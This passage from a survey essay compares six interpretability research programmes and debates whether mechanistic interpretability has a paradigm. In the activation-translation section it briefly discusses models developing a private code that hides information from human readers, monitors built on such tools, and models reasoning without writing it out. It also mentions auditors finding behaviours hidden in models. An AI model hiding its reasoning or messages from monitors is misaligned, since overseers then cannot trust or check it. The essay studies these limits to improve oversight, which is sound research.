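The second programme looks for mechanisms in the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued that sparse dictionaries reconstruct activations badly, leave the geometry of features unexplained, and don't yield one canonical set of units. They also pointed out that a network's weights hold everything it learns in training, so the weights are the natural place to look.

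A network's weights form one very long list of numbers, θ. Braun and colleagues write this list as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and ask for three properties. The components must be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights. They must be minimal, so that the network needs as few as possible for any one input. And each must be simple, meaning that it involves as little machinery as possible. If a network has one mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue, a single component should contain it, even if it is scattered over many neurons and layers. Removing the component should then make no difference to inputs that have nothing to do with the sky.

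Their first method had a loss for each property. The first measured how far the sum of the components was from θ. The second, for minimality, measured how far the output moved when the network ran with only the components estimated to matter most for that input. The third penalised components that spanned more directions or layers than they needed. The team tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, and recovered the mechanisms with small errors. But each component had as many entries as the network had weights, which makes the method computationally impractical for a large model.

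A second version, later in 2025, cut the cost by using rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece of a weight matrix consists of two lists, V and U. It multiplies the incoming activations by V to get a single number, then outputs that number times U. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, kept these pieces and added an adversary. Their method works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder, W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.
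2. Train a second network to give each piece an importance g, between 0 and 1, at every position in a text.
3. Multiply each piece by a number between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 must stay as it is, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Some of these numbers are random. An adversarial search picks others to do as much damage as possible.
4. Adjust the pieces and importances until the damaged network predicts nearly the same words as the original.

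The loss has five terms. Two measure the error under random and adversarial damage, and the other three penalise high importances, pieces that are important too often, and a large remainder.

Step 3 is stricter than a test that only removes all the seemingly unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece raises the score for "John" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would call both unimportant. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 3, so the new method has to count both as important. Step 3 also prevents a trivial solution in which every text in the training data gets its own component, which reproduces the right output for that text. This solution would fit perfectly but explain nothing, since it's just a lookup table. It fails because the other components ruin the output when they can be restored in any combination.

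Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 ended up in use, and the model needed only 205 of them on average at each position. Many have a clear role, such as responding to the word "it" or to newlines and the ends of texts. The method also handles attention, which is difficult for transcoders. In this model, a pair of pieces spread over several heads produces much of the attention to the previous word, which researchers often attribute to a single head. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroys the attention to recent words in all of the heads that had much of it.

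The reconstruction is decent. With every piece switched on, the rebuilt model is as good as the original was after 82% of its training. With only the important pieces on, that figure falls to between 8% and 12%. The last part of training brings small gains, so even a modest loss in performance produces a low percentage. By the same measure, an autoencoder with 16 million latents scored 10% when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4. The method lost less accuracy than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, however the team counted the parts. This advantage disappeared when the team trained both methods for the same range of objectives, although the transcoders did badly on any objective except their own.

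The method's most serious weakness is that an adversary can find combinations of pieces labelled unimportant whose removal wrecks the model. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination, the KL divergence between the damaged model's predictions and the original's is 0.83 (zero means they agree). After 320 steps it is 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too much to ask, because an adversary can exploit random noise in circuits that are barely in use, but they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They also concede that they have shown how information flows between the pieces without yet explaining what the network computes with it. They edited one piece by hand to make the model finish emoticons with "o", but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects.

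This programme does well by Lakatos's test because its change in method implied a prediction that could have failed but held up. If every unimportant piece must be removable in any combination, a bigger dictionary shouldn't cause feature splitting. The team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (on a stricter count than before). With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. However, this difference could reflect the method more than the networks, and all the evidence comes from small models.

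### Causal abstraction

In causal abstraction, researchers first write down an algorithm that might explain a behaviour, then test whether the network carries it out. The basic unit is a variable in the algorithm, which they match to some part of the network's activations.

Take a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. To test this, researchers run it on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 9. They take the activations that supposedly hold the first subtotal in the second run, which would be 9, and patch them into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. If those activations really hold the sum of the last two numbers, the subtotal is 14 and the answer should be 1 + 14 = 15. The two algorithms agree on every ordinary sum, so only the swap can distinguish them. Researchers repeat this with many pairs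 of inputs and report the score

agreement = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's ÷ all swaps

A subtotal needn't sit in a few convenient neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore had the computer search for the directions to swap. If the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched activations are

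h = h₁ + RᵀR(h₂ − h₁)

where h₁ comes from the first run and h₂ from the second. This replaces the part of h₁ that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. Training picks the R that gives the highest agreement. On a small network that compares two pairs of objects, and judges whether both pairs match or both differ, agreement reached 100%.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. They asked it whether a price fell between two bounds. The algorithm that fitted best used two yes-or-no variables, one for each bound, and it still fitted well when the instructions changed. Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark *MIB* to compare ways of locating variables. The learned directions did best, while the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw dimensions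 of the activations.

Someone has to think of the algorithm first. This is easy for comparing prices, but no one can write down the algorithm for answering a medical question, let alone for deciding to deceive someone. The search for R can also be too flexible, and there are proofs that, without limits on the search, almost any network matches almost any algorithm.

Lakatos's test fits this programme awkwardly. Each proposed algorithm yields hundreds of risky predictions, one for each swap, so individual explanations can fail clearly, which is a virtue. But causal abstraction offers few general claims about networks. Its main prediction was that searching over directions would find variables that a search through single neurons had missed. Geiger and colleagues confirmed this, though a search with more freedom was always likely to find more.

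### The return to single neurons

The fourth programme studies neurons directly, without a learned dictionary, because its proponents think the neuron was a good unit of analysis all along. Cammarata describes the aim as "rapid normal science on the network itself" and thinks the field gave this up because it misread its early evidence.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames ordinary design problems that made the late layers overflow. After retraining the model at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons, Cammarata found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. The redesigned model also stayed readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where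 a large version has several for specific cars. If superposition were the main cause of the unreadable neurons, one would expect smaller versions to pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron instead.

Cammarata attributes most of what still looks like polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its triggers had nothing in common.

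Language models are harder to redesign, so researchers study their neurons as they are. A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Most earlier work examined only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron contributes. To study the contribution, Shone and Dunlap translate w into words with a tool called the J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is poised to put into words. The lens estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the eventual output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) point out in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and their improved lens works mostly by discarding those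 positions.

Shone and Dunlap used the lens to answer an old objection that neurons in different layers aren't comparable because each layer represents things in its own way. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Recalling a fact involves many neurons, but they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so facts are still readable.

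Tigges and colleagues tested the view on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights. They identified three ways the view could fail: neurons might have no identifiable role, they might respond to too many things for a short description to cover, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. They switched off weak activations, traced which other neurons drive each neuron and use its output, grouped these connections into a few roles, and had an AI agent write a description. Using the description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, although this is fairly easy because the alternative was random text. A harder test was to simulate the neuron word by word. When they removed a neuron and put the simulation in its place, the simulation undid 73% of the damage they considered recoverable, at least where the neuron was strongly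 active. The descriptions also let a model write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion words and word pieces.

The best criticism so far concerns how few neurons matter. For each word, the Qwen model runs only some of its groups of neurons, called experts, plus one shared group that is always on. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest neurons, they left the shared group on. inneratom-ai counted that group too, and the percentage of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%, or 12% with a better way of ranking the neurons. In two other models of this type, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the words before sending them to the experts. inneratom-ai hasn't checked whether this happens in the Qwen model, and thinks it may not.

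Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Although neurons need no extra training, they steer models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models.

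The programme made a risky prediction about InceptionV1, that if the design was at fault, a better design should make the neurons readable. The prediction came true. The programme's claims about language models are less secure, because any stray trigger could be called an offshoot. For the programme to progress in Lakatos's sense, its researchers need to specify in advance which combinations of triggers would count against it. The labelling study that inneratom-ai plans, to test Cammarata's 90% estimate, would be a good place to start.

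### Models that translate activations into text

A fifth group of researchers trains a language model to describe another model's activations in plain English. Their basic unit is therefore a sentence, and they have stopped looking for parts, at least for some purposes.

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) inserted the other model's activations among the oracle's own. They trained the oracle on questions with known answers, such as whether a text was positive or negative, or which words came just before. They then tested it on kinds of questions it had never seen. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that other researchers had trained a model to hint at but never say. Oracles with more varied training performed better, and the best ones matched or beat earlier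 methods based on a model's internals on all four of the paper's main tasks. On three of those tasks, they were the best method of any kind.

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in the middle where the list of latents would be. One model, V, turns activations h into a description. Another, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both models for reducing

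‖h − R(V(h))‖²

If R can rebuild the activations from the description "a question about the New Testament; the answer is probably John", then the description must contain much of the information in those activations.

Some phrases in the description may still be false. V might add a plausible detail that R ignores, which would hardly change the error. The two models could also develop a private code, in which an odd choice of words carries information that a human reader would miss. Oracles have a similar problem, because a fluent answer might come from the activations or be a guess based on the topic. Researchers can check these outputs by deleting part of a description or by steering the original model, but those checks require the other programmes' methods.

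Developers find these tools useful anyway. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, while fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard. Developers want these tools because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes reveals less than it used to.

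This programme is the clearest case of a microscope. Karvonen and colleagues correctly predicted that an oracle would generalise to models whose secrets it had never encountered, but that prediction was about oracles. A description of an activation doesn't explain how the network produced the activation or what happens to it next, so the programme has yet to predict much about how networks work.

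### Networks built to be readable

The last programme tries to avoid the problem by training networks whose circuits are simple to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on computer code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The basic unit is again the neuron, but each neuron has few enough connections for a person to list them.

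To find a circuit, the researchers chose a simple task and removed as much of the network as they could while keeping good performance on it. One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another tells the two kinds apart, and an attention head then copies the result to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

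One of these circuits led to a successful prediction, a good small example of what Lakatos wanted. To close a nested list, the model has to track how deep the nesting is. The circuit estimates this depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause the model to underestimate the depth. When they tested this, the model made that mistake.

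These sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Companies are therefore unlikely to build their main products this way. The programme's wider importance depends on whether ordinary networks use similar circuits, and OpenAI's attempts to connect sparse models to existing ones are preliminary.

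### Where the programmes conflict

The programmes differ in what researchers have to train before they can explain anything, and in how far they have got with large models.

| Programme | Basic unit | What researchers must train | Example model | New prediction confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs | Latent | Autoencoders or transcoders | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing a planned rhyme changes the line |
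| Parameter decomposition | Rank-one piece of a weight matrix | The pieces and a network that rates them | 67 million weights | Extra capacity causes no feature splitting |
| Causal abstraction | Variable in an algorithm | Usually the directions to swap | Alpaca, 7 billion weights | Results of individual swaps |
| Single neurons | Neuron | Nothing | Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | A better design makes late neurons readable |
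| Translation into text | Sentence | A language model that describes activations | Anthropic's production models | Only about the tool itself |
| Weight-sparse networks | Neuron with few connections | The whole network | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Long lists mislead the model |

The first and fourth programmes contradict each other on whether networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. Anthropic argued in 2023 that they do, in which case studying single neurons is a mistake. If they mostly don't, the dictionaries that researchers have spent years building to separate those features are unnecessary.

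A possible compromise is that something like superposition happens in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors (2026) takes this view in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, on the grounds that the residual stream has a greater need for compression and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors, who also worked on parameter decomposition, adds that the latest method finds fewer active pieces in the neuron layers than there are neurons. The totals confirm this. The 67-million-weight model has four layers of 3,072 neurons, or 12,288 in all, while the entire decomposition uses only 9,972 pieces, including some in attention. However, the method penalises the use of many pieces, so it could be missing rare ones. If Linsefors is right, sparse autoencoders still make sense for the residual stream, but there is much less reason to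 replace neurons with transcoders.

The first two programmes also disagree about feature splitting. Those who trust dictionaries can say that a larger one reveals finer features. Bushnaq and colleagues think the extra latents are artefacts, and a closer look at the transcoders in their comparison suggested that these were splitting old features rather than capturing new ones. Their view seems better, at least for that model. The worked example above also shows how the loss can reward a latent for representing a mere combination.

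The conflict between parameter decomposition and the study of neurons is milder. Both stay within the original network, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, employs leading researchers from each programme. Researchers in the two programmes disagree about whether a neuron is a complete mechanism or only a place where several mechanisms overlap. But neurons are only part of a transformer, so the neuron programme needs some other account of attention, which parameter decomposition could supply.

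The remaining programmes mostly do different jobs. Causal abstraction can test a claim about a latent, a neuron or a piece of a weight matrix, since swapping values works on all of them. It doesn't suggest what to look for, but text translators can. An investigator might reasonably ask an oracle what a model was "thinking", use neurons to find where the thought came from, and then test that explanation by swapping values. Weight-sparse networks provide small cases that show people what a correct answer looks like.

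Even the list of programmes is open to dispute. Barez and colleagues also count six research orientations, but they sort them mainly by aim. These include a "pragmatic" approach that judges methods by their value for safety, an "ambitious" one that seeks complete understanding, and a "developmental" one that studies how mechanisms form during training. Under this scheme, a sparse autoencoder could belong to the pragmatic or the ambitious approach, depending on who uses it. Programmes that are logically compatible can still compete because they share funding and staff. Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from the first programme mainly because safety work was urgent, not because an experiment had refuted it.

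## Whether the field already has a paradigm

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argues that the mechanistic branch of interpretability was never preparadigmatic, although the existence of six programmes with six different basic units looks like good evidence that the field is. Sharkey, whose team at Goodfire works on parameter decomposition, thinks the branch took its paradigm from the study of brains and has worked within it ever since. Sharkey also thinks this paradigm isn't very good.

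### What the field inherited

Sharkey traces mechanistic interpretability to computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and connectionism, which flourished in the 1980s and tried to explain thought with networks of simple units. Sharkey treats the two as a single paradigm, made up of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a legitimate contribution, and claims that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all of it.

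Four of the concepts are basic to current work: networks represent things; one representation can involve many neurons; several representations can share the same neurons and add together; and a network can build abstract representations on top of simpler ones, as neuroscientists think the visual system does. Sharkey credits the third idea to Paul Smolensky's work of 1990. Barez and colleagues describe some of the same earlier work, including two studies that would pass for interpretability today. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks learn representations spread over many units, and that some of the units encode recognisable properties. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman compressed a small network's internal state to a few numbers and tracked how they changed as the network read a sentence.

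The methods have precedents in neuroscience too. Interpretability researchers often study a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did much the same in 1959, when they showed patterns to cats and recorded which ones made a cell in the visual cortex fire. Ablation corresponds to burning or cooling part of a brain, and steering resembles switching cells on with light. Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges.

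As for standards, researchers in both neuroscience and interpretability can build a reputation by finding a neuron that responds to something interesting. A 2005 study reported a cell in a human brain that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and a 2021 study reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network.

Sharkey calls interpretability's inheritance from computational neuroscience unfortunate, because that field has made slow progress despite many years of work. But interpretability can still have a paradigm even if its researchers are unhappy with it.

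### Two waves and a crisis

Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes smaller ones called "waves", each with its own concepts, methods and standards. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Many people in deep learning then doubted that trained networks contained any structure worth finding, so a researcher could contribute by finding some.

Polysemantic neurons ended this wave. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, explained why they were such a nuisance. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can study those one at a time. The essay also presented the circuit that made superposition seem likely. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons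 that mostly detect dogs. It had a clean car neuron and apparently mixed it up on purpose. (This is the circuit that Cammarata, who helped write the essay, now thinks everyone misread.)

Sharkey finds it odd that polysemantic neurons caused a crisis. Neuroscientists had known for years, perhaps since 1998, that one cell can respond to several unrelated things, which they call "mixed selectivity".

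The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, and sparse autoencoders soon became its main method. For a while it looked a lot like normal science. When researchers noticed that autoencoders understate the strength of features, for example, they published a flurry of fixes. Other problems didn't go away, and Sharkey lists them as anomalies:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey suspects that many of the other problems follow from this one.
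- Small dictionaries miss features, but the latents in larger dictionaries aren't basic units either. They split into narrower ones.
- Some latents suffer from absorption, which means that a general latent stays silent on inputs it should cover because a narrower latent has taken them over. A "New Testament" latent might fire on texts about Matthew, Mark and Luke but not on texts about John, because a "John" latent already handles those.
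- The arrangement of features is unexplained. Some models represent the days of the week around a circle, and a theory of separate directions doesn't explain why Monday should be next to Tuesday. It also doesn't explain where a feature with several dimensions begins and ends.
- It is unclear what it means for one representation to span several layers or attention heads. Researchers have proposed partial solutions, but these don't fit together.

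Attempts to use autoencoders for practical tasks gave mixed results. Sharkey thinks disappointing results from Google DeepMind in 2025 finally pushed the second wave into a crisis, in which people openly question its assumptions. A crisis doesn't require everyone to be unhappy, and Sharkey praises recent work within the second wave, including Anthropic's attribution graphs.

A third wave would have to resolve the anomalies, and Sharkey hopes that parameter decomposition will supply part of it. The approach treats mechanisms as basic and defines a feature as any property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This would explain how a representation can span several layers, because the weights of one mechanism can lie in several layers. Splitting should also stop, because the parts have to add up to the network's original weights, whereas an autoencoder can always add latents.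 The focus on weights departs from neuroscience, where researchers mostly record cell activity because connection strengths are so hard to measure. In 2025 Sharkey cautioned that all this held only in theory, and that "a theory doesn't make a paradigm".

### What the critics think is missing

Olah and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2020. They found Kuhn's account of preparadigmatic fields "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today", because researchers didn't agree on what to study, how to study it or how to evaluate the results. They were especially worried about evaluation. Deep learning researchers wanted benchmarks, while human-computer interaction researchers wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested borrowing a third standard from natural science, that researchers make falsifiable claims about a network. For example, someone who understands a circuit should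 be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

Sharkey uses the same essay as evidence that the field inherited a paradigm, because its main claims apply old connectionist ideas to new networks. Those claims are that features are the basic units and that weights connect them into circuits. Both readings seem right, since the concepts were old but the field lacked a standard for evaluation.

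That complaint still applies. Barez and colleagues describe once-separate communities converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability", but they also find that the field's scope and standards are still evolving.

Daniel Tan proposed in 2024 that a paradigm for the field should be well supported, apply widely and give researchers something to build on, and scored the leading candidates out of five. Tan gave the highest scores to a mathematical description of transformers that Anthropic published in 2021, which splits a model's calculation into many nearly linear paths. But Tan considers it too low-level, in the way that a complete account of an animal's chemistry would be correct and fundamental but wouldn't show whether the animal has goals.

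The idea that features are directions scored lower, with three for support and two for each of the others. When researchers look for a direction and don't find it, they can blame the data, the model or the theory, and they can't tell which is at fault. The idea mostly explains successes after they happen. Superposition scored three, four and five. Tan thought it was probably true but noted that much of the evidence consisted of polysemantic neurons, which have other possible causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three of them. The simplest is that the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one pointing along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both features affect both neurons, so each neuron looks polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular, so the layer can represent both features without superposition.

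The marks are one person's impressions, but Tan's argument depends instead on the claim that researchers without the right abstractions will misread good data. Tan borrows an example from Lucius Bushnaq, in which a network tracks the entropy of a physical system and the person studying it has never heard of entropy. This person sees a feature that rises both when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and wrongly concludes that the feature is polysemantic. The measurements are accurate, and a bigger dictionary wouldn't correct the mistake.

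Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about the concepts researchers do have in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean a part of the model, such as a direction in its activations, and sometimes to mean a property of the input, such as being about the New Testament. Philosophers call the part the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Confusing them means confusing what a model represents with which part of the model represents it.

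Williams and colleagues give a case where this affected experiments. Researchers had trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and some described the result as the model's "belief". Two philosophers, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, showed that the probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless the model uses it to guide its behaviour. Later researchers built better datasets and intervened on the activations to test whether the model used them that way.

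Williams and colleagues also question whether splitting, one of Sharkey's anomalies, is a problem. It is a problem only if a network has one correct decomposition, and they doubt that it does. A biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these is the true level. Similarly, a large dictionary and a small one may both be fine for different purposes. This is right about levels in general, but the analogy seems weaker for autoencoders. Biologists can explain how cells make up organs. Nobody has shown that the latents of a large dictionary make up those of a small one in the same orderly way, and absorption, which can leave a "New Testament" latent that fails to activate on John, suggests that they often don't.

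The most recent criticism comes from theorists. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgment than on simple mathematical laws. They want a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which would relate to interpretability roughly as physics does to biology. They add that interpretability rests on often implicit assumptions: that features are directions, that features and circuits sit in particular parts of a network, that each matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones.

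This is a weak argument that the field lacks a paradigm. Cell biology began as a qualitative science. Olah and colleagues point out that microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. The list of assumptions even supports Sharkey's argument, because people who share unspoken assumptions about their subject have much of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm. But researchers now dispute several of those assumptions.

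### What neuroscientists would make of a microprocessor

If interpretability inherited its methods from neuroscience, it matters whether those methods work. Testing them on brains can't show this, because nobody knows the correct explanation of how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

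Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a chip found in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate every one. Jonas and Kording studied the chip as if it were an animal, treating three games as its "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

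First they damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether it could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs at startup and another doesn't, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that some are dedicated to Donkey Kong.

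Jonas and Kording next looked at what individual transistors respond to. A few were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though the researchers knew that the ones they displayed had no direct role in setting it. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, using a method related to those behind sparse autoencoders. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct but did little to explain how the chip processes information. None of the analyses produced the description an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches instructions, decodes them and carries them out.

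Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, and that they simulated only the games starting up because the simulation was too slow to play them. They also thought that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can get closer to this by, for example, patching activations between a question about the third Gospel and one about the fourth, which keeps almost everything else the same.

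Being able to measure and change everything inside a system doesn't guarantee that researchers will understand it, though. People often say this access should make artificial networks easier to understand than brains, but Jonas and Kording had the same access to the processor they studied. They thought a better theory would most obviously have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Tan makes the same point about entropy.

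None of this refutes Sharkey, who never claimed that the inherited paradigm was a success. But Sharkey describes a standard under which researchers contribute by showing that a unit seems to be involved in something interesting, and the Donkey Kong transistor would have met it.

### The replies to Sharkey

One commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted that interpretability inherited its ideas from computational neuroscience. The ideas on Sharkey's list mostly date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped so much that it is hard to say which field they belonged to. Researchers in nearly every experimental science also damage parts of a system to see what happens. The commenter asked how much the computational neuroscience of 1990 to 2020 had contributed to interpretability, and whether interpretability would look very different if computational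 neuroscience had never existed.

Sharkey's own history supports this objection. If the first wave of interpretability researchers had learned their methods from neuroscience, they would have known about mixed selectivity and wouldn't have needed years to recover from finding polysemantic neurons. Sharkey also notes that few neuroscientists have started studying artificial networks. The two groups evidently had similar ideas, but they don't look much like one community. Sparse coding is the clearest case of interpretability taking an idea from neuroscience. Elsewhere the evidence shows only that the ideas are similar, and Sharkey concedes that knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time but not a huge amount.

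Another commenter complained that Sharkey had left out explainable AI. According to this commenter, Olah's label set the new methods apart from the older ones, but the new methods then failed in the same ways, which surprised only people who hadn't read the older literature. The complaint has some merit. Barez and colleagues note that arguments about whether attention patterns explain a model's output resembled earlier ones about saliency maps. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that probing, an older technique, now often counts as mechanistic. One could write a history that treats explainable AI as the parent field about as easily as Sharkey's, and more of the people in it would have met each other.

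Adam Shai wasn't convinced that parameter decomposition is a new paradigm. He rewrote part of Sharkey's essay as an advertisement for "activation decomposition", which is roughly what the second wave already does. The rewritten version read almost as well. Sharkey replied that the essay had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave, and that a method designed to fix the second wave's problems was bound to resemble it. Other readers asked whether the method avoids those problems. Its parts have to add up to the whole network, so nothing is left out, but researchers could still end up with many small parts they understand and one large part they don't. And if unrelated mechanisms need the same weights at full strength, the method might not be able to separate them.

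The method has improved since then. In a May 2026 post, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), Sharkey's team called it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The evidence for this still comes from the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Not everyone at Goodfire expects a third wave to take over the field. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, forecasts that no single tool will dominate. Balsam expects parameter decomposition to be useful for attention and a different tool to be useful for the residual stream. That second tool would represent a rabbit with a few dimensions (ears in one place, face in another) instead of a single direction.

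The writer TsviBT objected to the essay's title, saying that people who call the field preparadigmatic mean it has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, and that they need a word for this. TsviBT suggested "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". Tan thought it was enough to say that the field lacks good paradigms. TsviBT replied that a proper word would identify a kind of field, with its own lessons for how to do research and build institutions.

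Sharkey's main concession is that the answer depends on which parent field is chosen. If mechanistic interpretability is a branch of neuroscience, it inherits that field's paradigm. If it is a branch of machine learning, it could "very validly" count as preparadigmatic, because it has had to fight for recognition there and still has to establish an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. Sharkey prefers the first view, largely because of a personal route into the field, and accepts that the choice is subjective.

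### Which disagreements are about words

After this concession, Sharkey and TsviBT agree that researchers share some concepts and methods, and that these aren't good enough. They mainly disagree about whether to call that a paradigm. Kuhn's 1969 revision supports Sharkey's use of the word, because it allows even the rival schools of early optics to have paradigms. But this also means that having a paradigm is little evidence that a field has matured.

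Olah and colleagues add to the confusion by using Kuhn's term "extraordinary science" both for communities that never had a paradigm and for those whose paradigm is in crisis. Under that usage, the field they described in 2020 and the one Sharkey described in 2025 both count as extraordinary science.

Masterman's categories help more, because they let us check part of the argument against evidence. Sharkey describes waves that follow one another, each with its own crisis. In Masterman's multiple-paradigm science, the paradigms exist side by side, and the evidence from 2026 fits that better. Some researchers have gone back to single neurons, the unit of the first wave, while others still train dictionaries, and causal abstraction doesn't belong to either wave. Specialists in language processing were probing networks throughout both. Sharkey's waves probably describe one community fairly well,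 the people who followed Olah's group from image models to autoencoders. Kuhn allowed for communities that small, so Sharkey's account could be right for that community even if it is wrong for the field as a whole.

Whether the anomalies reveal anything about networks is also a factual question. An anomaly is a result that the paradigm should explain but doesn't. The first item on Sharkey's list, that the field can't define its basic unit, is instead a gap in the field's foundations, which one would expect before a paradigm rather than late in one. Splitting is a result, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that in a small model it disappeared when they changed the method. Cammarata's retrained image model suggests that even the polysemantic neurons that ended the first wave were partly a product of bad design. If so, researchers in the second wave spent several years solving a problem that was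 much smaller than it looked.

Shai and Sharkey disagree about how far the current concepts are from the right ones. Shai thinks they are far away, because researchers have had intelligent systems that are easy to experiment on for several years, and the approach borrowed from neuroscience hasn't got very far with them. Sharkey thinks the next paradigm could be quite close to the present one, and that slow progress on brains is weak evidence of how far away to look. Nobody knows how to measure this distance. The closest thing to evidence is whether the current concepts lead to surprising predictions that come true, and so far they have done so mainly for single behaviours and small models.

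## The case for judging interpretability by its usefulness

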